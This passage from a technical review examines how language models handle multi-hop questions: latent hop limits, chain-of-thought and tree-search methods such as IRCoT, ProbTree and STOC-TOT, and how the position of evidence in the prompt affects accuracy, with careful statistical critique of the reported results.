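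One hypothesis is that a model's early layers recall many associated facts at once, possibly including the answer, and its later layers select among them. If so, a model can know every fact in a two-hop question and still fail, either because the longer question doesn't trigger recall of the right facts strongly enough or because the later layers select the wrong one.

The evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. It comes from two older models, and GPT-J answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly. An answer that appears before the facts it depends on could also come from a shortcut, such as a remembered association between the first name in the question and the answer. Liu and colleagues regard shortcuts as part of the same process of broad recall. But if many of the correct four-hop answers came from shortcuts, the early readings are weak evidence of how a model combines four facts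 when it has no shortcut. The two-hop account still holds, because the inversion did not occur on two-hop questions.

### How many hops models manage now

Newer models can do considerably more without written steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, combined real facts that were unlikely to have appeared together into questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

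| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without the filler, Gemini scored only 46% and 18%. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Greenblatt couldn't switch off the model's reasoning. Instead, he started its replies for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

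Language models are much better at recalling several facts than at using one fact to find the next. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of questions right when it had to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled such a sum, it got 36%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from about 86% to 7%. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but the extra look-up probably accounts for most of the drop.

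By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer questions with more hops without written steps. Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions, told the model to answer immediately, and checked that it used no reasoning tokens. He estimates its limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One question starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version of the question identifies the city less directly than the last.

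| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% looks like a limit on the number of steps. But the percentages come from asking each question 20 or 50 times, and we can't judge a model's general performance from one family of questions. Subramani also warns that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one.

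*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63% on a separate look-up test with up to ten hops. That test appears to supply the links in the prompt, which would make it much easier than recalling them. Claude Opus 4.5 also did far better with tables of facts in its prompt than from memory, and it answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when Greenblatt repeated the problem and the tables.

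Subramani suspects that Astra improved because it has a looped design, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. This would fit the results from the small looped network, but that same month Raschka still described reports about Astra's architecture as rumors.

### What writing the intermediate answer changes

When a model writes "John Lennon", the name goes back into the network at the first layer. The second look-up can then use every layer, so it no longer matters which layers hold which fact. The look-up also starts from a written name, as it did when the model learned the fact. A looped network feeds its internal state back through its layers, while a chain of thought feeds back text and can do so for as long as the model keeps writing.

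*Omanic*, a set of 967 four-hop questions by Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), shows how much written steps help recent models. One question asks which political party was founded in an author's country a certain number of years before 1968. The model has to know that Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida* and came from Ireland, calculate that seven people can form 35 committees of three, and then find the Irish party founded 35 years earlier, in 1933. The answer, Fine Gael, is one of four options.

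| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

Gu and colleagues also asked the four parts of each question separately. Even when a model got all four right, it got the combined question right only about 60% of the time when answering directly. If the models picked an option at random whenever they couldn't solve a question, they solved only about 47% and guessed the other correct answers.

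A chain of thought added 21.9 points on these questions. Some of that gain may come from better mathematics rather than from writing down names, because every question in *Omanic* includes some mathematics, where chains help anyway. The gain also depends on the multiple-choice format. Without answer options, a chain raised GPT-5.4's exact match score only from 22.9% to 27.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 20.7% to 14.8%. Such strict scoring probably understates the benefit, but these figures are a reason not to rely on the multiple-choice gain alone.

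Writing steps can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. The benefit of writing steps shrank with each part the model got wrong, and with three wrong parts, accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with direct answering. Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor. A wrong intermediate name may even reduce accuracy, because the model then answers a question about the wrong person.

Errors also increased toward the end of the questions. With direct answering, the models got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to rely on their own earlier answers. Giving them the correct earlier answers lowered the error rate by only 4.7 percentage points. Most of the difficulty was therefore in the last step itself, which often has to combine two earlier results, as with Ireland and the 35 years, although Gu and colleagues emphasize how errors build up across steps. Chain-of-thought prompting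 reduced errors at every step, but the last step remained the hardest. GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought still got about 20% of the fourth steps wrong, compared with 4% to 7% of the first three.

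## Multi-hop questions over documents: chains, search trees and question decomposition

Documents supplied with a question can give a model facts it doesn't know. The model then has to find the relevant documents among the distractors and combine what they contain. These questions are a fairer test of tree search than StrategyQA, where GPT-4 had to supply the facts itself and tree search scored only one point higher than chain-of-thought prompting.

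*STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) compared direct answering, chain-of-thought prompting and tree-of-thought search with its own tree method. Every method answered the same 400 questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, with distractors present. In that tree method, the model proposes sub-questions, answers each from the documents and estimates how likely each path is to lead to the right answer. A program multiplies the estimates along each path and returns the answer from the highest-scoring one. The model must also build its answers from words in the question or the documents. For GPT-4, this restriction was only an instruction in the prompt.

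The table gives GPT-4's scores, with exact match first and F1 second.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 51.0 / 65.0 | 31.5 / 41.2 |
| Chain of thought | 52.0 / 66.8 | 32.5 / 44.2 |
| Tree of thoughts | 55.0 / 68.5 | 35.0 / 47.3 |
| STOC-TOT without the word restriction | 59.5 / 73.0 | 38.5 / 51.0 |
| STOC-TOT | 62.0 / 76.3 | 42.0 / 55.3 |

### What 200 questions can show

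An exact match score from *n* questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers. For 51% of 200 questions, that is 3.5 points, so the score could easily be off by seven points either way. If we treat two such scores as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about five points and must reach nearly ten points to be statistically significant. STOC-TOT's lead over direct answering is significant on both datasets, but its lead over chain-of-thought prompting is only just significant.

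Because the methods answered the same questions, a sharper test can compare two methods using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Bi and colleagues don't report how many such questions there were, but their totals limit what the test could show. The tree beat the chain by six questions on HotpotQA, which is significant only if the chain never succeeded where the tree failed. The tree's five-question lead on MuSiQue is too small to be significant even then, as is the chain's two-question lead over direct answering on each dataset. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that a chain beats direct answering here, or that an ordinary tree beats a chain. Sprague and colleagues likewise found no overall gain from chain-of-thought prompting on MuSiQue across the 14 models they tested.

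STOC-TOT beat the ordinary tree by 14 of 200 questions, or seven percentage points, on each dataset. On one dataset alone, that lead is statistically significant only if the two methods disagreed on no more than about 40 questions. Over both datasets together, the lead is about twice its standard error even without comparing the methods question by question, so it is probably real.

Better reasoning may explain only part of the gain. The word restriction accounts for 2.5 of the seven points on HotpotQA and 3.5 on MuSiQue, and it could raise exact match without improving the reasoning, by bringing the model's wording closer to the accepted answer. In one case GPT-4 wrote "1969 to 1974" and got no credit because the accepted answer was "1969 until 1974". STOC-TOT also calls the model many times per question, and Bi and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over several chains that used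 the same amount of computation.

Weaker models gained much less. With STOC-TOT, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored within about two points of what they scored with an ordinary chain, and on HotpotQA the ordinary tree did slightly worse than the chain. Both models had to judge their own paths, and they may not have done this well enough for the search to help.

### Alternatives and parts

The branches in a tree of thoughts are alternatives, which computer scientists call OR branches. In the Game of 24, a player can start with 13 − 9 or with 10 − 4, and one successful branch is enough. Many multi-hop questions instead divide into parts, called AND branches, and the model has to answer all of them.

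Extra branches raise the chance of success if they are alternatives and the program can recognize the right one, but lower it if every branch is required. Suppose each branch succeeds independently with probability 0.8. At least one of two alternatives then succeeds 96% of the time, but two required branches both succeed only 64% of the time.

The table shows what happens when a program gives each film its own branch to answer the question "Which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*?"

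| | Branches treated as alternatives | Branches treated as parts |
|---|---|---|
| First branch | *La La Land* → Damien Chazelle → 1985 | *La La Land* → Damien Chazelle → 1985 |
| Second branch | *Tenet* → Christopher Nolan → 1970 | *Tenet* → Christopher Nolan → 1970 |
| Next operation | Keep the branch with the higher score | Give both dates to a final step |
| Result | One date and nothing to compare it with | 1970 is earlier, so *Tenet* |

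Both branches on the left are correct, but neither contains the answer. Keeping both wouldn't help, because an ordinary tree cannot pass the 1970 from one branch to the other. The tree can still solve the problem if a single branch looks up both directors and both dates in turn. That branch is a chain, and a second branch that starts with *Tenet* repeats the same four look-ups in a different order.

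STOC-TOT's prompt treats the parts of a question as alternatives. In one exemplar, the question is whether Tokyo and Busan are in the same country, and the written thought is that the model could find either Tokyo's country or Busan's. Each becomes a separate path, although answering the question requires both.

Multiplying the estimates along a path can make this worse. If the model gives every step a probability of 0.9, a path that stops after one step scores 0.9, while a complete three-step path scores only 0.73. To avoid this, the model would have to recognize that the short path is incomplete and give it a lower probability. The method did sometimes return the answer to an intermediate question, but these cases and those with no answer together made up only a quarter of its errors.

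Questions with several required parts are also more common than HotpotQA's labels suggest. HotpotQA classed only 34 of the 200 test questions as comparisons, but when Bi and colleagues sorted 100 of them by hand, 41 had parts that a model could solve in any order. One of these asks about a former basketball player who played for the Charlotte Hornets in 1992–93 and later coached the Charlotte Sting. HotpotQA labels it a bridge question, although the player has to meet two separate conditions.

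### Merging branches

*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) adds a way to combine the results of different branches. It represents each piece of the model's output as a point in a graph, with an arrow to every later piece that uses it as input. Unlike a point in a tree, a point in this graph can have several incoming arrows, so the model can receive the results of different branches in one prompt.

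Besta and colleagues measure the effect by counting how many earlier thoughts could have influenced the final one. Suppose a method generates about 1,000 thoughts and each branch splits in two. In a tree, the last thought on a branch can draw on only about ten others. If the branches merge, the final thought can draw on nearly all 1,000. The last step of a single long chain can too, but the model has to write that chain one step at a time. A chain can therefore join parts, but it can't easily redo one part without carrying on from the mistake.

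They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on sorting digits, finding the items that two sets share, counting keywords and merging legal documents. For sorting, the program splits the list and has the model sort each piece, then merge the results. On lists of 128 digits, the median number of errors was about 62% lower than with tree-of-thought search, and the cost was more than 31% lower. The advantage grew with list length. Compared with a second, deeper version of the tree, the graph method was negligibly better on 32 digits but made about 69% fewer errors on 128.

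This is good evidence that merging helps once someone has divided a task sensibly, but the researchers supplied the division themselves, as a fixed plan of operations that the program followed. With a multi-hop question, the model usually has to work out the parts from the wording, and it may not be able to state one part fully until it has answered another.

### Looking up one fact to find the next

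The second difficulty is greatest when the model has to search for its documents. For example, a search for "In what country was the roller coaster Lost Gravity manufactured?" finds a page about the ride that doesn't mention the country. The model has to find out that Mack Rides built it before it can search for where that company is based.

Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, let a chain of thought direct the search. They belong to the team that built MuSiQue, and they call the method IRCoT:

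1. A keyword search program fetches a few paragraphs, using the whole question as its query.
2. The model reads them and writes one sentence of a chain of thought.
3. The program searches with that sentence and adds the new paragraphs to the collection.
4. The model and the program repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chain reaches an answer or has eight steps.
5. The model receives the collected paragraphs, at most 15, in a new prompt and answers the question from them.

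With GPT-3, the collection contained more of the gold paragraphs than a single search found, by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 12.5 on MuSiQue and 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Answers improved too, but IRCoT changes both the evidence and how much the model writes. An appendix to the paper separates these effects by pairing each kind of search with each way of producing the final answer. The table gives GPT-3's F1 scores on 500 questions per dataset.

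| Evidence | Final answer | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 41.0 | 19.0 | 38.5 |
| None | Chain | 47.5 | 25.2 | 41.2 |
| One search | Direct | 50.7 | 20.4 | 46.4 |
| One search | Chain | 53.6 | 29.4 | 54.8 |
| IRCoT | Direct | 60.6 | 36.0 | 63.5 |
| IRCoT | Chain | 60.7 | 36.5 | 68.0 |

When the evidence came from a single search, writing a chain before answering added nine points on MuSiQue. Better evidence raised the score for direct answering on MuSiQue by 15.6 points, and with that evidence a chain added only half a point. On HotpotQA, a chain added almost nothing once the model had the better evidence. Perhaps the chain had helped the model recall facts missing from the single search, which the better evidence then supplied.

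So most of the gain came from evidence, but the model found that evidence by writing a chain. The intermediate sentence about Mack Rides helped because it made a good search query. A second chain still helped noticeably only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 4.5 points. Many of that dataset's questions require a comparison after the model has found the facts.

Results from Flan-T5-XXL, a smaller model with 11 billion weights, support this reading. With IRCoT's evidence, its score on MuSiQue fell from 30.8 to 24.9 when it wrote a chain in the final step instead of answering directly. Its direct answers still scored five points higher with IRCoT's evidence than with evidence from a single search. A model can answer incorrectly even with the gold paragraphs in its prompt, and their position in the prompt also matters.

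### Searching as an action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the model more control than IRCoT does. The model writes a thought, chooses an action and reads the result, then repeats. It can search for a Wikipedia page, look for a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. IRCoT automatically uses each new sentence as a query, whereas in ReAct the model can also use a thought to change its plan or conclude that a search has failed.

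The table shows PaLM 540B's exact match scores on HotpotQA, where the model received only the question.

| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.7 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 |
| Self-consistency over 21 chains | 33.4 |
| Actions without written thoughts | 25.7 |
| ReAct | 27.4 |
| Self-consistency, with ReAct if fewer than half the chains agreed | 34.2 |
| ReAct, with self-consistency if it found no answer in seven steps | 35.1 |

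ReAct alone did worse than both a chain from memory and direct answering. Its search tool was deliberately weak, returning only the first five sentences of a page, and only if the model gave the right title. When Yao, Zhao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the chain's, and the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

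The two methods failed in different ways, which helps explain why the combinations did best. Still, the better combination led self-consistency by only 1.7 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in planning tasks, such as those in a simulated household, to exemplars that closely resemble the test problem rather than to alternating thoughts and actions. Its experiments don't cover questions over documents.

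Both IRCoT and ReAct follow a single chain of steps. If the model names the wrong company in an early step, later searches gather evidence about that company, and the model has no separate record of the question's other parts to check the company against.

### Carrying confidence up a question tree

*Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ProbTree, a method that uses a tree whose branches are parts of the question. The model first divides the question into sub-questions, and divides those again if necessary. A sub-question can contain a placeholder for an earlier answer, as in "When was #1 born?" The program then works from the simplest questions up to the original one.

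At each point in the tree, the model can answer in up to three ways. It can use its memory, it can read paragraphs from a search, or it can combine the answers to the sub-questions below. The program keeps whichever answer has the highest confidence. For the first two, confidence is the average log probability of the words in the model's explanation. These values are negative, and a value closer to zero means more confidence. When the model combines *n* sub-answers, the formula is

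confidence = (d + s₁ + … + sₙ + e) / (n + 2)

where d is the confidence in the way the model divided the question, s₁ to sₙ are the confidences of the sub-answers, and e is that of the final explanation.

An average can hide one low score. If d, e and the first sub-answer all score −0.1 and the second sub-answer scores −0.9, the average is −0.3. The combined answer would then beat an answer from documents at −0.35, even though it depends on a sub-answer the model was quite unsure of. When every part has to be right, the lowest sub-answer score might be a better guide.

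The table compares F1 scores for a later GPT-3 model on 500 questions per dataset. Cao and colleagues reran IRCoT and self-ask with the same model, search program and questions.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain without documents | 46.7 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| Chain after one search | 53.2 | 25.7 | 48.1 |
| Self-ask with search | 49.4 | 33.4 | 66.6 |
| IRCoT | 60.2 | 34.2 | 63.8 |
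| ProbTree | 62.6 | 41.5 | 71.8 |

ProbTree's lead on HotpotQA could be chance, but its lead on MuSiQue is too large for that. The tree helped most when the model had to work out separate parts and then join them. On questions like the one about *La La Land* and *Tenet*, which compare the results of two chains of facts, ProbTree scored 95.2 and IRCoT 79.0. On plain comparisons, ProbTree scored 88.2, slightly below IRCoT's 91.6. On MuSiQue, it led IRCoT by nearly 12 points on three-hop questions but by only about three on four-hop ones, where it scored just 23.3.

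Cao and colleagues also replaced the tree with a sequence of simple sub-questions, keeping the choice between memory and documents. This lowered F1 by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 2.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but by 12.4 on HotpotQA. The drop on HotpotQA was large partly because the sequence always returned the answer to its last sub-question.

One HotpotQA question asks which Canadian rock band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in a certain hall of fame. The sequential method found the band, Rush, and then the drummer, Neil Peart, but returned his name as the answer. ProbTree also generated the unnecessary second question, but it gave the model both results along with the original question, and the model answered Rush. Adding a similar final prompt to the sequential method would probably have fixed the error without a tree.

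Without search, ProbTree lost about 18 points on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and almost 30 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, far more than it lost without the tree. This is in line with the IRCoT results.

Automatic scoring also limits what these comparisons show. Cao and colleagues examined 50 of ProbTree's errors from each dataset and judged that more than half were faults in the scoring or the accepted answers, such as marking another valid name for the same person as wrong. They were judging their own system, so the true share may be lower, but a gap of two or three F1 points could easily come from how the answers were worded.

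ProbTree also needs a lot of computation because it tries every available way of answering at every point. Bahloul and Malberg (2025), in *From Roots to Rewards*, reran it with Llama 3.3 70B and had a language model judge whether the answers were right. Accuracy was 71.4% on HotpotQA, 74.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 44.8% on MuSiQue. A version that tried the options in order and stopped once a small classifier judged an answer reliable scored 70.4%, 77.0% and 44.2%, which suggests that much of ProbTree's extra computation was unnecessary.

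They also trained a program to choose the next operation, including whether to discard part of the tree and divide the question again. In its best setting, it matched ProbTree's accuracy on MuSiQue with a little over half as many model calls. But its accuracy depended heavily on how training weighed correct answers against computation, and the other two settings scored only about 28%.

### Voting on how to divide the question

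If the model divides a question badly, correct sub-answers may not help. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Trees*, try to prevent this before the search begins. Their model lists what the question asks for, which people or things it names, and which it refers to without naming. It then divides the question into parallel parts, which it can solve separately, or sequential parts, where one answer completes the next question. It can also leave a simple question undivided.

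The model produces five trees, and the program selects the most common shape, measured by depth and number of sub-questions. This filters out unusual ways of dividing the question, but two trees of the same shape can still contain different sub-questions. The program then works from the bottom of the tree up. For each sub-question, the model produces several candidate answers and the program keeps the most frequent one.

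The model can also output that it found no evidence, which lets the program repair the tree. One question depends on the continent where Ulises Solís was born. The tree had one step to find his birthplace and another to find its continent, but the search found no birthplace. The program dropped both steps and searched directly for the continent. That search returned North America, which led to the explorer John Cabot and then to the answer, his son Sebastian.

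Shi and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions per dataset. With GPT-4o mini, it scored 41.5 exact match on MuSiQue, against 38.5 for the best competing method, 63.0 against 52.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 52.5 against 51.0 on HotpotQA. The leads on MuSiQue and HotpotQA are only six and three questions, so either could be chance. The 22-question lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is more convincing, but that dataset may suit such systems especially well because its questions come from templates. Khot and colleagues suggested the same explanation when an earlier decomposition method beat IRCoT on it but not on HotpotQA or MuSiQue.

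Most of the benefit came from the first division. With Qwen2.5-14B, Shi and colleagues measured an F1 of 38.7 on MuSiQue when they limited the tree to one level, 47.6 with two levels, 49.6 with three and 50.0 with four. Removing the vote on the tree's shape lowered the score by only 0.8 points on MuSiQue and 3.1 on HotpotQA, so the model's first attempt at dividing a question was often good enough. The study did not test the same sub-questions in a single sequence, so its results don't isolate the effect of the tree structure.

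### When the search can't find a part

In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) check each hop before moving to the next. The model first writes down what the next search should establish, for example that a passage names the maker of Lost Gravity. After the search, they use a separate prompt to check whether the passage establishes it. If not, the model tries another search, and after repeated failures it rewrites the rest of the plan.

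With the new method, GPT-4o reached 58.3% exact match on HotpotQA and 41.4% on MuSiQue, using 1,000 questions per dataset. The best competing method with the same model, PRISM, scored 54.2% and 31.2%. F1 scores on HotpotQA were almost identical, 67.2 and 67.0, so the exact-match lead there may mostly reflect more exact wording. On MuSiQue the new method also led by ten points in F1.

The paper lists IRCoT at 34.2% on MuSiQue, but only for two-hop questions. Khot and colleagues report 26.5% for the full range of questions, using the older GPT-3 and a much smaller collection of paragraphs, so the two methods aren't directly comparable.

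Jeong and colleagues trace about 76% of the failures on MuSiQue to searches that didn't find the evidence. The failed runs had typically confirmed 60% to 64% of their hops before getting stuck on a missing bridge entity. Checking can stop a model from building on an unsupported fact, but the search still has to find the right paragraph.

The check is also unreliable. The model's judgment that it had reached the goal matched the correctness of the final answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA and only 60% on MuSiQue. However the question is divided, a program that relies on these judgments will sometimes accept a wrong answer to a sub-question and use it to answer the larger one.

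All these multi-hop results come from models that date from 2024 or earlier, so, as with the Game of 24, none of the experiments tests whether an external tree still helps a 2026 reasoning model. A fair test would need to give both approaches the same computing budget and search tool. It would also need to measure separately how often each approach found all the necessary evidence and how often it then combined that evidence correctly.

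## Moving the evidence around: how position in the context limits multi-hop answers

A model given all the gold documents may still overlook one, or it may find them all and fail to combine their contents. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to distinguish these failures by moving the gold documents to different places in the prompt, then testing the effect of telling the model which documents to read.

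Language models often have a position bias, meaning they use the same fact more reliably in some parts of a prompt than in others. Earlier studies mostly used questions that needed one document, and found that models often missed that document when it was in the middle of the prompt. With a multi-hop question, one of the needed documents may be in a position where the model uses it reliably and another in a position where the model often misses it.

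### Eighteen documents in three blocks

Zhang, Meng and Collier tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off. They used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 multiple-choice questions from NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events. Each prompt had 18 documents, two gold and 16 distractors, split into first, middle and last blocks of six. The MuSiQue prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format, which left little room for a chain of thought except when Qwen3-8B's thinking mode was on.

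They placed the gold documents in two ways:

- Both in one block, with one gold document at the start of the block and the other one to five places later.
- Split between two blocks, with each gold document at the same place in its own block, so that the two were six or twelve places apart.

The table shows exact match scores on MuSiQue for Ministral-8B, a model from the French company Mistral.

| Position of the gold documents | Exact match |
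|---|---|
| Both in the first block | 29.7% |
| Both in the middle block | 18.7% |
| Both in the last block | 15.0% |
| One in the first block, one in the middle | 21.5% |

Ministral's 21.5% in the split arrangement is below 24.2%, the simple average for the first and middle blocks. Zhang, Meng and Collier conclude that accuracy falls to the level of the worst-placed document, and call this the weakest link. That overstates the result for Ministral, because 21.5% is about as far from the middle block's 18.7% as it is from the average.

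Because the model needs both documents, the geometric mean is a better benchmark than the average. Suppose the model finds each document independently, with probability *a* in the first block and *b* in the middle block, and answers correctly with probability *c* once it has both. Its score would be *ca*² with both documents in the first block, *cb*² with both in the middle, and *cab* with one in each. The split score would then be the geometric mean of the other two, √(29.7 × 18.7), or about 23.6%. The actual score was only two points lower, so differences in how easily the model finds documents in each block would account for most of the effect.

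Other results fit the weakest-link idea better. On 600 MuSiQue questions, the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 38.2% with both documents in the first block, 32.0% with both in the middle and 30.5% when they were split. On three-hop questions, Ministral scored 20.9% with all three gold documents in the first block. Moving one to the middle block lowered the score to 14.1%, and moving all three lowered it to 13.5%. For the four models that scored higher with the documents in the first block than in the middle one, moving one document caused 70% to 91% of the loss from moving all three. The four-hop results varied much more.

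In the final version, published in July 2026, Zhang, Meng and Collier renamed the "Weakest Link Law" the "Weakest Link Effect" and limited the claim to their setting of 18 documents and three blocks.

### The advantage of coming first

The comparison between the two arrangements may not isolate the effect of splitting the gold documents. When both are in the first block, one of them is always the first document in the prompt. When they are split, the reported score averages over all six places in the block, so the earlier one is usually further in. If the first place has a special advantage, the split arrangement loses part of it.

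Supplementary results on 2WikiMultiHopQA allow a fairer comparison because they use the same four places, 1, 4, 7 and 10, for pairs within blocks (1 with 4 and 7 with 10) and pairs across blocks (1 with 7 and 4 with 10). On one type of question, Ministral averaged 34.3% with pairs within blocks (39.7% and 28.9%) and 33.4% with pairs across blocks (37.1% and 29.7%). The two averages stayed within 1.3 points of each other for all five models and both types of question, and also when places 6 and 12 replaced 4 and 10.

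So on this dataset, splitting the evidence between the first and middle blocks did almost no harm by itself. The objection may be weaker on MuSiQue, where Zhang, Meng and Collier report that scores with split evidence barely changed across the six placements.

### Distance or position?

Two earlier studies had concluded that accuracy declines as gold documents move further apart. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and two smaller models 20 documents per question. GPT-3.5 and MPT-7B generally did better when the gold documents were next to each other than when distractors separated them. Chain-of-thought prompting raised most of these two models' scores but did not remove the differences between positions. However, some of the adjacent arrangements put all the gold documents at the start or end of the context, where models tend to do best.

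In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) kept the last gold document at the end of the prompt and put zero to five distractors between consecutive gold documents. Accuracy generally fell as they added distractors. But each added distractor also pushed the earlier gold documents from the end toward the middle, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy fell because of the distance between gold documents or their position in the prompt.

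Zhang, Meng and Collier separate the effect of position from that of distance more clearly, although their design isn't perfect either. Within a block, moving the second gold document from one place after the first to five places after it usually changed accuracy by no more than about three points. Moving both documents to another block could lower accuracy far more, as with Ministral's drop from 29.7% to 15.0%. On the first type of 2WikiMultiHopQA question, with one gold document in the first block, moving the other from six places away in the middle block to twelve places away in the last block changed each model's score by less than two points.

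The one clear exception was 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that require an inference about family or other relations, such as identifying someone's grandfather. On these, as the gap grew from one place to five in the first block, Ministral's score fell from 31.7% to 20.7% and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 36.6% to 25.0%. This looks more like an advantage for the earliest places in the prompt than an effect of distance, because none of the five models lost even half a point in the last block as the gap grew. However, scores in that block were already low, which left less room for a decline. The pattern also suggests that three blocks are too coarse to describe how position affects these models' use of evidence.

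How similar pieces of evidence are in content may matter more than how far apart they appear in the text. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested systems that search collections of documents. When the evidence was on two pages of the same document, accuracy was 72.4% if the pages were similar in content and 34.8% if they were not. This relationship was much weaker when the pages came from different documents.

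### Telling the model where to look

To separate finding the evidence from combining it, Zhang, Meng and Collier added the hint "The answer is in Document X and Document Y" to the prompt, so that the model would use those two as its main reference. If a model fails only because it overlooks a gold document, naming the right ones should correct the failure. The table shows how many points the correct hint added on MuSiQue when both gold documents were in the same block.

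| Model | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 2.6 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The hint recovered 4.8 to 11.5 points in the last block, with the thinking model recovering the least. Zhang, Meng and Collier take this as a sign that the models mainly struggle to find the evidence and can usually combine it once they do.

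The gain is better read as an upper bound on the share due to finding the evidence, because the hint also helps in other ways. Revealing two locations implies that the model can largely ignore the other 16 documents, so it has less to search and fewer misleading facts to confuse with the right ones when it combines them. The MuSiQue prompt also allowed the model to reply that the documents did not contain the answer. The hint rules that out, so a model that would have given up may now guess correctly. However, if a model ignores the hint, the gain does not capture some of its failures to find evidence.

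The hint also helped in the first block, where position was least likely to be the problem. Subtracting that gain from the gain in the last block leaves 2.3 to 6.2 points, which is probably a better estimate of the part due to position. The hint did not fully restore accuracy. With it, Ministral scored about 22.9% in the last block, compared with 29.7% in the first block without the hint and 37.4% with the distractors removed. The remaining errors could come from failing to combine the facts or from still reading the named documents poorly.

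Wrong hints lowered scores severely on MuSiQue. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 38.2% to 19.0% in the first block when the hint named two distractors. When the gold documents were split and the hint named one of them correctly, models still tended to do better than with no hint, so finding even one more document helped.

On NeoQA, wrong hints did little harm and sometimes slightly raised accuracy. Zhang, Meng and Collier attribute this to the structure of the questions. MuSiQue consists mostly of bridge questions, whereas many NeoQA questions ask for separate facts, such as two dates, so a model that misses one at first can still find the other. They acknowledge that NeoQA's answer options may also help a misled model recover.

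### When a document is missing altogether

The weakest-link account holds only if the model needs every gold document. Huang and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue by removing the document for the first hop. They looked separately at questions where Qwen2.5-7B couldn't supply the missing fact from memory.

| Questions | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 26.0% → 20.8% | 40.3% → 14.8% |
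| Three hops | 28.6% → 29.1% | 38.5% → 27.1% |
| Four hops | 29.7% → 28.8% | 24.3% → 24.3% |

When the model answered directly, removing the document lowered its score little or not at all, so it must often have reached the answer by a shortcut or a guess. With a chain of thought, it scored much higher on two-hop questions but lost most of that score without the document. Writing out the steps apparently made the model follow the intended reasoning, which works only when all the evidence is present. This pattern did not appear on the four-hop questions.

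With all the documents present, all eight Qwen and Llama models that Huang and colleagues tested scored 0.8 to 8.2 points higher on MuSiQue with a chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues, by contrast, found no overall gain in their comparison. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues sometimes counted a chain as correct if its last line merely contained the accepted answer.

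### Thinking models and longer contexts

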